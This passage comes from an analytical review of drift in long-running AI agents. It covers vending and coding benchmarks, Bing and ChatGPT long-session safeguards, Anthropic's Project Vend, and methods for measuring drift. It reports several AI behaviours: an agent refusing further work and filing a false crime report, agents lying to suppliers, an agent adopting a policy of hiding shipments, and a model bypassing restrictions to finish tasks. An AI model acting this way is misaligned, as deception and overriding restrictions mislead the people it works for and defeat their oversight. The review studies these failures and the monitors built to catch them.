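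Kwon and colleagues could learn more from their existing data by plotting anger scores by turn, with a separate plot for each range of dispute lengths. They could also give an agent the opening messages of a human dispute and compare its next message with what the person wrote. If the difference was as large after one message as after eight, a longer history would not be the main cause.

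## Benchmarks that run agents for a long time

Most of the negotiations in these studies end within about a dozen rounds. Other benchmarks let agents work for hundreds or thousands of steps without anyone editing their history. These runs can show whether agents go wrong over a long task, but they are less useful for explaining why, because the work and its surroundings change along with the context. When an agent runs a shop, for example, its stock, its bank balance and the weather have all changed by day 100.

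### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find wholesalers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from factors such as price, weekday, month and weather. Each task is easy by itself, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes and look them up later.

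The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 after five hours. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

Most of these failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided in one run that the business had collapsed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini announced its tool calls in prose instead of making them,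 and continued this way for about 1,300 messages.

The o3-mini run looks like self-conditioning, since its context filled with its own failed calls, each followed by the same reminder to use its tools. Claude's imaginary closure is more like the wrong count in Serval's ledger, where one false value persisted and later steps followed from it. But nobody edited these histories to test either explanation. One run also recovered despite a bad history. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, and it restocked and made some sales.

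### Whether a full memory caused the failures

One possible cause is that the context had grown too long. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
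| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the day a model's memory fills and the day its sales stop is only 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence that growing input alone does not explain the failures. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, however, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that a full memory stops sales, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling on later days.

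The timing is better evidence that the growing context didn't cause the failures. The context stops growing once the memory is full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after that. If growth were the problem, sales should have stopped sooner. The content of the context kept changing, though, because each new message pushed out an old one. An agent could lose the email that explained a delivery but keep its own complaints about it.

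The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This fits the idea that accumulated text harms performance, but the evidence is weak because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

### Current models over a simulated year

These models are now old, and Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, has released a harder successor, *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents run the machine for a year and exchange 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

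By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of getting worse. In the original benchmark, every model used its tools less over time, with a marked drop after about day 120. Long runs therefore do not inevitably lead to the collapses seen in early 2025. Some of the improvement may come from the new version's better tools for notes and reminders.

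Steady tool use also doesn't establish that an agent's behavior is steady. An agent that sends as many emails in December as in January, but accepts worse prices, would look steady by this measure. Its income could also fall without any drift, because sales depend on the season. To hold these conditions constant, researchers could copy the business as it stood on day 200 and give the copy, along with the original agent's notes, to a new session of the same model. If the new session then earned more than the original agent, something in the original agent's accumulated context was probably hurting its performance.

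Even the best agents earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times Astra's balance. The estimate doesn't come from a human run, so it provides no month-by-month baseline. An agent that bargains poorly throughout, without drifting, will also finish far below it. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

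Claude Fable 5.2's low score probably had a cause other than drift. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes an Andon Labs post about the model, which ranked 12th. Fable recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the original paper. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The report describes this suspicion as lasting all year, so the model may have been too cautious from the start. Its behavior in the benchmark may also be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed to be real.

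Agents can lie early in a run too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's prices on day 6 of one run and on day 200 of another. On day 303 of one run, Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for soda, when the real price was $2.55. Individual examples like these can't show whether an agent lied more as a run went on. That would require counting lies per email in each month.

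Grok 4.7 also recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A note like this could turn a single decision into a habit, because the agent can read it long after the original messages have left its context.

### Agents that extend their own code

Software tasks show more clearly how an agent's past work affects what it does next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent doesn't know what later checkpoints will require, so an early shortcut can make later changes much harder.

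Each checkpoint starts a new session. The agent receives the files it wrote and the new requirements, but none of the earlier conversation. A decline from one checkpoint to the next therefore can't come from old messages in the context.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every branch. Each function f has a mass of

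mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with CC above 10 divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 25 lines, and two with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. Their masses are 80, 20 and 20, so erosion is 80/120, or 0.67.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one shared piece of code.

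The programs also failed many tests. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem without failing a test. By this standard, one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. When the researchers counted only the tests for the current checkpoint's requirements, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in each project's history. The table gives average levels and growth per step for both groups. A step is a checkpoint for agents and one sampled code change for people.

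| | Verbosity | Growth per step | Erosion | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.44 | 0.0144 | 0.68 | 0.0264 |
| People | 0.19 | 0.0022 | 0.34 | 0.0053 |

The agents' code was worse on average than people's and decayed faster, but most of the gap seems to be there from the start, as in the negotiation studies. The problems have 5.4 checkpoints on average, so erosion rises by about 0.12 from the first checkpoint to the last. If it rises evenly, the agents' average of 0.68 implies a starting level of about 0.62, far above the human average of 0.34. The same calculation puts the agents' initial verbosity at about 0.41, compared with 0.19 for people.

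The difference in growth is harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a change to a mature project may fix a single line. Human solutions to the same 36 problems would be a better baseline.

Prompting GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model then passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints. In most cases, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, about as fast as with the original prompt. Instructions fading over a long conversation can't easily explain this decline, because each session began with the prompt again.

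This decay may not be drift, because the existing code is part of the situation the agent responds to. A programmer who joins a messy project also has good reasons to follow its structure. Models may also imitate the bad style in the files, as they seem to imitate their own replies in a conversation. Researchers could separate these effects from those of the growing requirements by replacing the agent's code at checkpoint 4 with a clean program that passes the same tests. If the agent then added cleaner code, its earlier code was part of the cause. Orlanski and colleagues avoid such replacements because they want agents to build on their own earlier decisions.

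### Where longer tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied the length of tasks by either inserting extra steps that the agent could not skip or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

Success rates held up fairly well as the first few subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on web tasks and later on operating system and database tasks. If the chance of failing each subtask were constant, the biggest drop would come at the start. For example, an agent that completes each subtask with probability 0.8 would succeed on 80% of tasks with one subtask, then 64%, 51% and 41% of tasks with two, three and four. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests that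 agents are more likely to fail each subtask when the task is longer.

The longer tasks also contain more decisions that depend on one another and more goals to keep track of, so their later steps may be harder even if the agent doesn't change during the run. A cleaner test would keep an agent in one session while it worked through separate tasks of similar difficulty in random order. The tenth task would then be no harder on average than the first, so any decline would have to come from what the agent carried over from earlier tasks.

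To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort failures into seven types. Four types concern how a run unfolds: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly and building on earlier errors. Together they made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, memory limitations and what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting. On a sample of 40 failed runs, the model's labels closely matched a human annotator's.

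The last two types correspond to different explanations of drift. A memory limitation means the information has left the context. Catastrophic forgetting, in this paper, means the information is still in the context but the agent ignores it. In one example, a shopping agent filters for new products and many steps later puts a refurbished one in the cart. A larger context window would help with the first problem but not the second.

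These labels describe how a run failed but don't identify what would have prevented the failure. A run labeled as building on earlier errors might have failed even without those errors, and a run with the repeated mistakes that Sinha and colleagues counted might also have failed without them.

### How often agents recover

An early error matters less if the agent notices and fixes it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors and recoveries, and three researchers checked every label. Without outside help, the agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors. The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but the web tasks involved a different model and agent program.

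When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78. The model by Wang, Wen and colleagues assumes a constant recovery rate, which doesn't fit these figures well. On desktop tasks, agents fixed at least a quarter of all errors within two steps but never fixed 45% of them. At a constant rate high enough to explain the quick recoveries, agents would eventually have fixed most of the remaining errors too, unless the runs ended first. Agents therefore probably notice some errors almost at once and may never notice others.

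Agents made at least one error in 727 runs. They completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery probably helps, but easy tasks could also make both recovery and success more likely. The runs with only some recoveries had at least two errors each, so their tasks may have been harder.

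After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. Alternatively, some types of error, such as typing into the wrong field, may be easy to fix every time. Telling these explanations apart would require recovery rates for the same types of error in runs without an earlier recovery. The result is not evidence against self-conditioning, because it concerns what agents do after an error, not how likely they are to make one.

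Newer models may recover from errors more often. On desktop tasks in which all three models tested made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What longer time horizons imply

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, but the tasks have changed since then, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

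This progress doesn't show that agents have stopped drifting. If the hazard of failure is constant, a horizon of 27 hours of human work implies a hazard of about 2.6% per hour (ln 2 / 27). But a hazard that climbs steadily from 1% to 4.1% over those 27 hours gives the same horizon.

Horizons can also grow while self-conditioning stays as strong as before. In the model based on the share of past errors, with b = 0.5, cutting the error rate on a clean record from 1% to 0.1% lowers the final rate from 2% to 0.2%. The agent gets much further before it fails, but its error rate still doubles over the run.

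A long time horizon puts an upper limit on how many failures drift could have caused on this kind of task. If a model completes half of its 27-hour tasks, drift and all other causes together account for failures in at most the other half. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally become unreliable early in a long task. The horizon doesn't give a safe number of steps, because METR measures the time a person would need, and an agent may take far fewer or far more steps than a person would.

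The limit also applies only to drift that makes the agent fail its task. METR's new tasks have answers that can be checked, and coding agents can often run tests and correct themselves. An agent that negotiates and slowly becomes too generous has no such test to run. A coding agent can also pass a task while its code becomes harder to maintain, and that run would still count as a success in the time horizon calculation.

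## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run AI products see long interactions that no benchmark includes. They learn of failures from complaints, news reports and their own logs, and they often fix several things at once. Their reports can therefore show that something went wrong in a long session, but rarely whether the session's length caused it.

### Long chats with Bing

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, the company reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone.

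Microsoft suggested that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person asking. These explanations match two proposed causes of drift, accumulated text and influence from the other party, but Microsoft published no test of either. It added that provoking the wrong tone took a lot of prompting, so users who tried to provoke it would have long sessions even if length itself had no effect on the model.

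On February 17, another *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. After five turns, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft also reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, a kind of figure that companies rarely publish. But it did not give the total number of chats or separate failure rates for short and long ones.

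Microsoft raised the limit to six rounds after users complained (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By June 2023 it was 30 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift" and listed the limit as the remedy.

The higher limit doesn't show that the drift had stopped. Microsoft was changing the product daily during the preview, and few people seem to have had sessions long enough to test it. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft wrote in September 2023 that nobody reached 30 rounds. Parakhin wrote that the limit by then mostly served to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation.

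### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

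The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only the training's effect on the replies can weaken. OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for the effect to weaken or how often this happens. The later request may also differ from the first, and that difference, rather than the conversation history, might explain the changed reply.

OpenAI promised to strengthen the safeguards, and two months later *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. OpenAI's latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The new version of GPT-5 was also safer than the old one, and its safety held up better in longer conversations. This suggests that the old version became less safe as conversations got longer, as one would expect from drift, although later messages may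 also have been harder to handle.

The 95% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say whether it refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies, most long conversations could still contain a failure. OpenAI also cautioned that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm in ordinary traffic had fallen by 65%. It had recently retrained the default model, redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The estimate doesn't show how much each change helped or whether long conversations improved more than short ones. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but this figure doesn't show how long those conversations were.

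OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update, to how ChatGPT handles requests that look harmless without the user's earlier messages. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If the 50% is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share was at most two thirds before the update.

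These tests measure nearly the opposite of drift, because the model is supposed to answer differently given the history. A model that answered as it would in a fresh context would fail. A fresh-context control alone would not distinguish this desirable caution from drift.

OpenAI also began to carry some information from one conversation to the next in "safety summaries", short notes that the system keeps for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could affect a new conversation from its first reply, before any drift within that conversation.

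### An AI shopkeeper

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was called Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. The full history would not have fit in its context window, so it had tools for keeping notes.

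Employees talked Claudius into many discounts and some free items. When one of them pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This looks more like a return to its usual behavior than like drift. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. The return to discounts is also the opposite of own-history deference, because Claudius went against the plan it had announced.

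On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

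The agent then identified the date as April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. After repeating this explanation to employees, the agent returned to normal.

The episode fits the idea that one false statement in the context makes related ones more likely. But the agent recovered with its false claims still on record, and a second invention may have helped it recover. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. A single episode also can't show that a long run was necessary. Replaying the afternoon several times, with and without the invented conversation, would be a better test of whether that conversation caused what followed.

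Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before responding to requests for new products. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared.

The improvement doesn't show which change worked, or that the agent accounts for all of it. Employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which Anthropic acknowledges helped, so part of the improvement may have come from them.

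Anthropic also introduced a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both also cost the shop revenue. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. A developer who tracked only discounts would have concluded that the shop had become much stricter.

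In Project Vend, the two agents sometimes chatted all night, and their business conversations turned into exchanges about "eternal transcendence". One message gave a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. This is the project's clearest example of a conversation changing as it went on. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the case resembles Ko and Geiping's experiments, in which copies of a model talking to each other moved toward a typical endpoint. Anthropic stopped this behavior with more forceful prompts, but did not report how many rounds usually passed before the conversation changed.

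When employees lost interest in trying to trick the agents, Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the reporters talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. This shows that determined people could exploit the agent. It doesn't show how often ordinary customers would succeed, or whether the agent became easier to persuade over time.

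### A Pokémon player that repeated itself

Google describes a similarly long-running agent in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on its models of that name. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built it to play the video game Pokémon Blue. A program stored the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns.

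When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. The pattern fits Wan and colleagues' suggestion that models treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate. But difficult puzzles could have caused both the repetition and the longer context.

False beliefs could also last a long time. The agent spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. Later remakes of the game require this, but Pokémon Blue has no such item. The mistake came from the model's knowledge of other versions, not from its context. However, Google explains that misinformation could then spread through the agent's goals and summaries and take a long time to undo. Google calls this "context poisoning".

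Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini tried to point out errors in the agent's play, but it sometimes contributed to these fixations. It read the same context as the agent, so the same false information could mislead both. In a second run, the agent was prompted to play as if it were new to the game. This prevented several false beliefs, though it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge.

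One result comes close to a fresh-context control. The main agent struggled with mazes in which the right route led away from the goal. A separate instance of Gemini, which the agent could call to find routes, solved one of these mazes on its first attempt. Google notes that this works if the context is not too long. But the route finder also had specialized instructions, so the shorter context may not fully explain its success.

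Some changes depended on the state of the game, not the length of the interaction. When the agent's Pokémon were in poor health, it repeatedly reasoned about the need to heal them or escape, and it sometimes stopped using the route finder altogether. A researcher who saw only that the agent was using its tools less could mistake this for gradual drift.

### Long agent sessions in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use within the company, the model sometimes bypassed restrictions to finish its tasks, and OpenAI paused access to it.

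OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. This is direct evidence that run length still affects recent systems, but OpenAI did not publish failure rates or the run lengths at which the problem appeared.

The bypassed restrictions are weaker evidence of drift. OpenAI points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Longer runs would therefore contain more unwanted actions even if the model never changed.

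OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When it reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model didn't always misbehave in the same way again, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It did not disclose how many sessions this involved.

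Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results separately for single requests and longer conversations. In longer conversations, the model behaved much like Claude Opus 4.8, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

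These comparisons show whether a new model is better than an old one, but not whether either changes during a conversation. Two models could have similar scores even if both became less careful after 20 rounds. Comparing single requests with conversations can settle that only if the final request is the same in both.

Reports of good results also need to state the sample size. A September 2026 correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a developer tested 100 independent long sessions and found no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 30,000 failures in a million such sessions.

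### What operators could publish

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, and operators have little to report when a long session goes well. Without knowing how many sessions of similar length went well, a reader can't tell whether a problem is common or rare.

The most useful figure would be the failure rate in each round, along with the number of sessions that reached that round. But users who stay for many rounds differ from those who leave early. Suppose 99,000 ordinary users each have a five-round session, and the model fails in 0.1% of their rounds. Another 1,000 users each try to provoke it for 30 rounds, and it fails in 5% of theirs. The table shows what the operator of this hypothetical product would see.

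| Rounds | Sessions | Failure rate, all sessions | Failure rate, 30-round sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100,000 | 0.15% | 5% |
| 6–30 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

Across all sessions, the failure rate rises more than thirtyfold after round 5, although the model's behavior toward each kind of user does not change. This is visible in the last column, which covers the same sessions from start to finish. Operators should therefore also report how often the model failed in the early rounds of sessions that later became long. This does not remove all bias, because a failure can prolong a session if the user stays to argue about it.

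A useful disclosure would also define what counts as a failure, explain how the operator selected and judged the sessions, and state when the system compacted the context. For agents, it should give the number of actions and tokens as well as the elapsed time, because an agent may do very little during a day spent waiting for a delivery.

Finally, operators should report each version of a model separately, because a conversation that lasts weeks may include replies from more than one version. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compares the default ChatGPT model of August 15, 2025 with an updated one from October 3. In a conversation that ran from September to October, later replies could have differed from earlier ones because OpenAI had replaced the model.

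## Measuring how far an agent has moved

Detecting drift requires choosing a baseline to compare the agent's later behavior with, even when the log of the run is complete. Suppose the bicycle seller's average demand in round 3 is $240. The table compares this with four baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Average demand | What the comparison shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
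| Human sellers in round 3 | $250 | The agent asks $10 less than people do | Whether the agent or the people changed |
| The agent's own round 1 | $300 | The agent's demand fell by $60 | Whether new facts justified the fall |
| A new session given the round 3 situation | $280 | The history lowered the demand by $40 | Which part of the history did so |
| A run of the same length without a buyer | $290 | Bargaining lowered the demand by $50 | Whether the buyer gave good reasons or just wore the agent down |

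Only human data can show how much change is normal for a person. *REALTALK* (2025) collected conversations between people over 21 days and compared how each person expressed emotional intelligence with two different partners. Some people stayed much the same, while others adapted to their partner. A simulated person whose manner never changes may therefore be less realistic than one whose manner changes a little.

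The agent's own first rounds are the cheapest baseline. Averaging several of them reduces noise, but it can also hide drift that starts early.

A run without interaction, like the solo runs by Zheng and colleagues, shows how much the agent changes by itself. A scripted partner is a compromise between a solo run and a live conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) includes a condition that fixes the partner's nine messages in advance, so the partner can't react to the agent and pull it further in the same direction.

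Luz de Araujo et al. (2026), in *Persistent Personas*, used another baseline, the same model without an assigned persona. As conversations got longer, models with a persona answered more and more like models without one. This baseline shows the direction of the drift, which here was toward the model's default behavior, as would happen if the influence of the instructions faded.

### Building a fresh-context control

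To build a fresh-context control, a researcher stops a run at a decision, saves the full context and writes a summary of the current situation. The researcher then gives a new session of the same model the original system prompt, the summary and the same decision. The model answers many times from both the saved context and the new session, to average out chance.

The summary should contain every fact that gives the agent a good reason to act one way or another. For the bicycle seller, these include the buyer's offers, the bicycle's condition and the number of rounds left. The seller's latest demand also belongs there, because the buyer has heard it and might walk away from a higher one. It is less clear whether to include the seller's earlier demands. They are part of the situation, but the series $300, $270 could also lead the new session to continue the pattern that the control is supposed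 to remove. Running the control with and without the series would show how much it affects the agent's behavior.

A poor summary can create the appearance of drift. Suppose the buyer mentioned an identical bicycle for $210 and the summary leaves this out. The agent might ask for $300 in the new session and $240 in the original, and the whole $60 difference would look like drift even if the other bicycle justified it. A poor summary can also hide drift. If it describes the seller as "increasingly flexible", the agent may ask for $240 in the new session too. Having a program copy facts from the log is therefore safer than letting the agent summarize its own behavior.

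The agent in the new session also gets the facts in a tidy list, while the agent in the original session has to find them in a long conversation. Adding the same list to the end of the original context removes this difference. But the list may then act as a reminder, as the correct count did in Serval's ledger, and reduce the drift that the researcher wants to measure, so it helps to run the original both with and without the list.

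Researchers can check a summary by running the control in round 2, when there is hardly any history. If the two versions already differ a lot, the summary is the first thing to suspect.

### Asking questions in a copy of the run

An agent may not face the same decision in every round, so researchers often ask a fixed probe question, such as the lowest price the seller would accept. Asking it during the run changes the run, because the question and answer stay in the context. An agent that has just stated a limit of $250 may hold to that figure in the next round, and it may copy its earlier answer when asked again.

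*PICon* (2026), a method for questioning simulated people, asks some demographic questions twice in one session. This can reveal contradictions in a persona's answers, but a matching second answer could just be copied from the first.

To avoid these problems, researchers can copy the run at the chosen round, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, models played personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 3,952 conversations. At each checkpoint, a copy of the agent filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, and the original conversation continued without the questionnaire or the answers in it.

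If the agent uses tools, the copy needs its own files and accounts, or the researcher has to turn the tools off. Otherwise the copy could send a real email while answering a test question.

Nobody can copy a person in this way, so a human baseline should use different people in each round. Otherwise, someone's first answer could affect their second.

### Comparing choices, amounts and curves

The right measure depends on what the agent produces. For choices between separate options, such as cooperating or defecting, researchers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of choice frequencies and M is their average, it is

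JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for frequencies with no option in common. Suppose an agent cooperates in 90% of decisions in round 1 and 50% in round 10. The average is 70%, and the divergence is about 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if cooperation had risen from 50% to 90%, so the measure shows the size of a change but not its direction.

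Some software returns the square root instead, which would be 0.38 here, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. Small samples also produce a positive score even when the agent hasn't changed. With five equally likely options and 20 choices per sample, two samples from an unchanged agent score about 0.07 on average.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats every option as equally different from every other, which makes it a poor measure for amounts. If an agent always gives 10 tokens in round 1, the divergence is 1 whether it always gives 11 or always gives 20 in round 10. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. For two samples of equal size, it is the average difference between paired values after both samples are sorted from smallest to largest. The distance is 1 token for the change to 11 and 10 tokens for the change to 20.

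The Wasserstein distance also detects changes that leave the average the same. Suppose four agents each give 10 tokens in round 1, and in round 10 two give 5 and two give 15. The average is still 10, but the Wasserstein distance between the two rounds is 5.

Curves of unequal length, such as the anger in a short and a long dispute, need a rule for deciding which points to compare. Dynamic time warping lets one point match several points on the other curve. If the curves are a and b, the lowest total cost of matching them up to points i and j is

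C(i, j) = |a_i − b_j| + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)]

The value at the end of both curves is the distance between them. For example, one dispute might have anger scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The first 0.2 in the short dispute can match the first three scores in the long one without adding to the distance, so the distance is 0.

This measure is useful for checking whether anger rises and falls in the same way in two disputes, even at different speeds. Using it, Kwon and colleagues found an average distance of 0.86 between two human disputes and about 1.05 between a human dispute and a GPT-4.1 one. Because the measure ignores timing, it can't show when drift began.

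### Comparing written answers

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) measured drift in what a persona writes about itself. A model playing a client, such as an 18-year-old student seeking advice, talked to another model. Before the conversation and at set points during it, a separate copy of the client answered three questions: what values guided its decisions "in this situation", how it usually coped with stress or uncertainty, and what motivated it at this stage of life.

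An embedding model turned each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If u is the list for the first answer and v the list for a later answer to the same question, then

drift = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

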